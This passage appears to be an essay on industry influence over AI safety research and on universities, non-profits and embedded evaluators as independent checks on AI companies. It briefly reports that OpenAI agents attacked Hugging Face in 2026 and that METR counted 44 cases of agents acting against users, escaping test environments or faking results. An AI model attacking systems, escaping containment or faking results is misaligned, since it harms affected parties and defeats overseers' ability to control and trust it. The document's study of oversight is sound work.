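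Even this is a correlation. A food company may pay scientists to find what it wants, or it may fund only studies that it already expects to go well. In the second case, every scientist could be honest and the published record would still be biased. Nobody appears to have done a similar count for AI safety research, but it would be worth doing, for example by comparing how funded and unfunded teams rate the same company's model.

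*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that the technology industry controls the data that scientists need to study its products, as well as much of the funding. Food companies mostly lack this control over data, because a nutritionist can buy a cereal and analyse it. A computer scientist who wants to know what a model learned from its training data usually has to ask the company.

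Disclosing business ties is the easiest safeguard, but academics do not always do it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a 2024 policy paper, also led by Bommasani, because five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. They included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The 2025 index discloses such ties much more fully. Wan and colleagues disclose that one team member, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and that another, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work.

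### The gap in computing and staff

Klyman's move is only one case, and figures on how many academics leave for companies are harder to find than complaints about the departures. The shift of model building to industry is better documented. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that most notable models now come from industry and that developers release few of them with their training code. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the training or study how it went wrong.

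IBM said it spent $10 million on one small model, which is as much as the American national center receives in a year and well over 100 times one of Canada's first Catalyst Grants. A university can still do good work on models that other people have built. But to study how a training method affects a large model's behaviour, it may need a donation such as Nvidia's computing pledge in Britain, which would also tie it to the industry.

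### Why non-profits investigated the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, produced the main published outside investigation. METR tests what advanced models can do, and Redwood studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

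The simplest explanation for the absence of a university is that OpenAI chose whom to let in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike among the outsiders OpenAI worked with. The model most responsible for the incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so nobody could have investigated it properly from outside. There is no public sign that OpenAI approached a university or that one offered to help.

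A university would also have struggled to work as fast as the non-profits. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before OpenAI's talk at a security conference on 5 August. They published on 26 August, about four weeks after starting. A university's lawyers can easily spend that long on a contract, especially if it must settle who may delay a paper. A professor may also have classes to teach, and interviews with a company's staff could require ethics committee approval.

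METR and Redwood accepted conditions that many universities would have resisted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that the company could redact the text. The investigators said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited the period they could examine. Fortune gives this period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives it as 26 June to 13 July.

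Confidentiality is harder to maintain in an ordinary university department. If a researcher leaked details of an unreleased model, OpenAI might seek damages from the university, which has far more to lose than a small non-profit. Someone might also demand the researchers' notes for a lawsuit or an official inquiry, and a public university may have to release some records under freedom of information laws. These risks give a university reason to hesitate, though Carnegie Mellon already does confidential work at its Software Engineering Institute.

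According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An academic team could do this too if it had the same access.

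### Universities and the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. By late November neither company appeared to have named a university among its evaluators.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice was controversial because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

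Anthropic later gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block METR's publications but can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* names only one other organisation that Anthropic has approached, Hugging Face.

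OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

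This is still a clear improvement on 2025. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers' results were under a non-disclosure agreement or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its own safety documents. Apollo's new terms also compare well with those NIST offers universities, because Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction limits its conclusions.

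A university that wanted to take part might not qualify as independent. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's evaluators must not hold shares in the company or receive funding from it. An individual professor could meet that condition, but many leading universities could not if it applied to the whole institution, because AI companies fund their laboratories and hire their staff as advisers. The non-profits have funding problems too. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators to do the work. A university at least pays its professors whether or not a company likes their results.

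Universities may be more useful for improving the tests than for carrying them out. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who also worked on the European code, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people had not yet learned to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. She called evaluating several agents working together "a mess". A team with four months inside a company will have little time to solve that problem, while university researchers can spend years on it and test many of their ideas on public models. They can also check the evaluators. Only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed which outside parties they had hired to assess risk, and Google and Meta were not among them.
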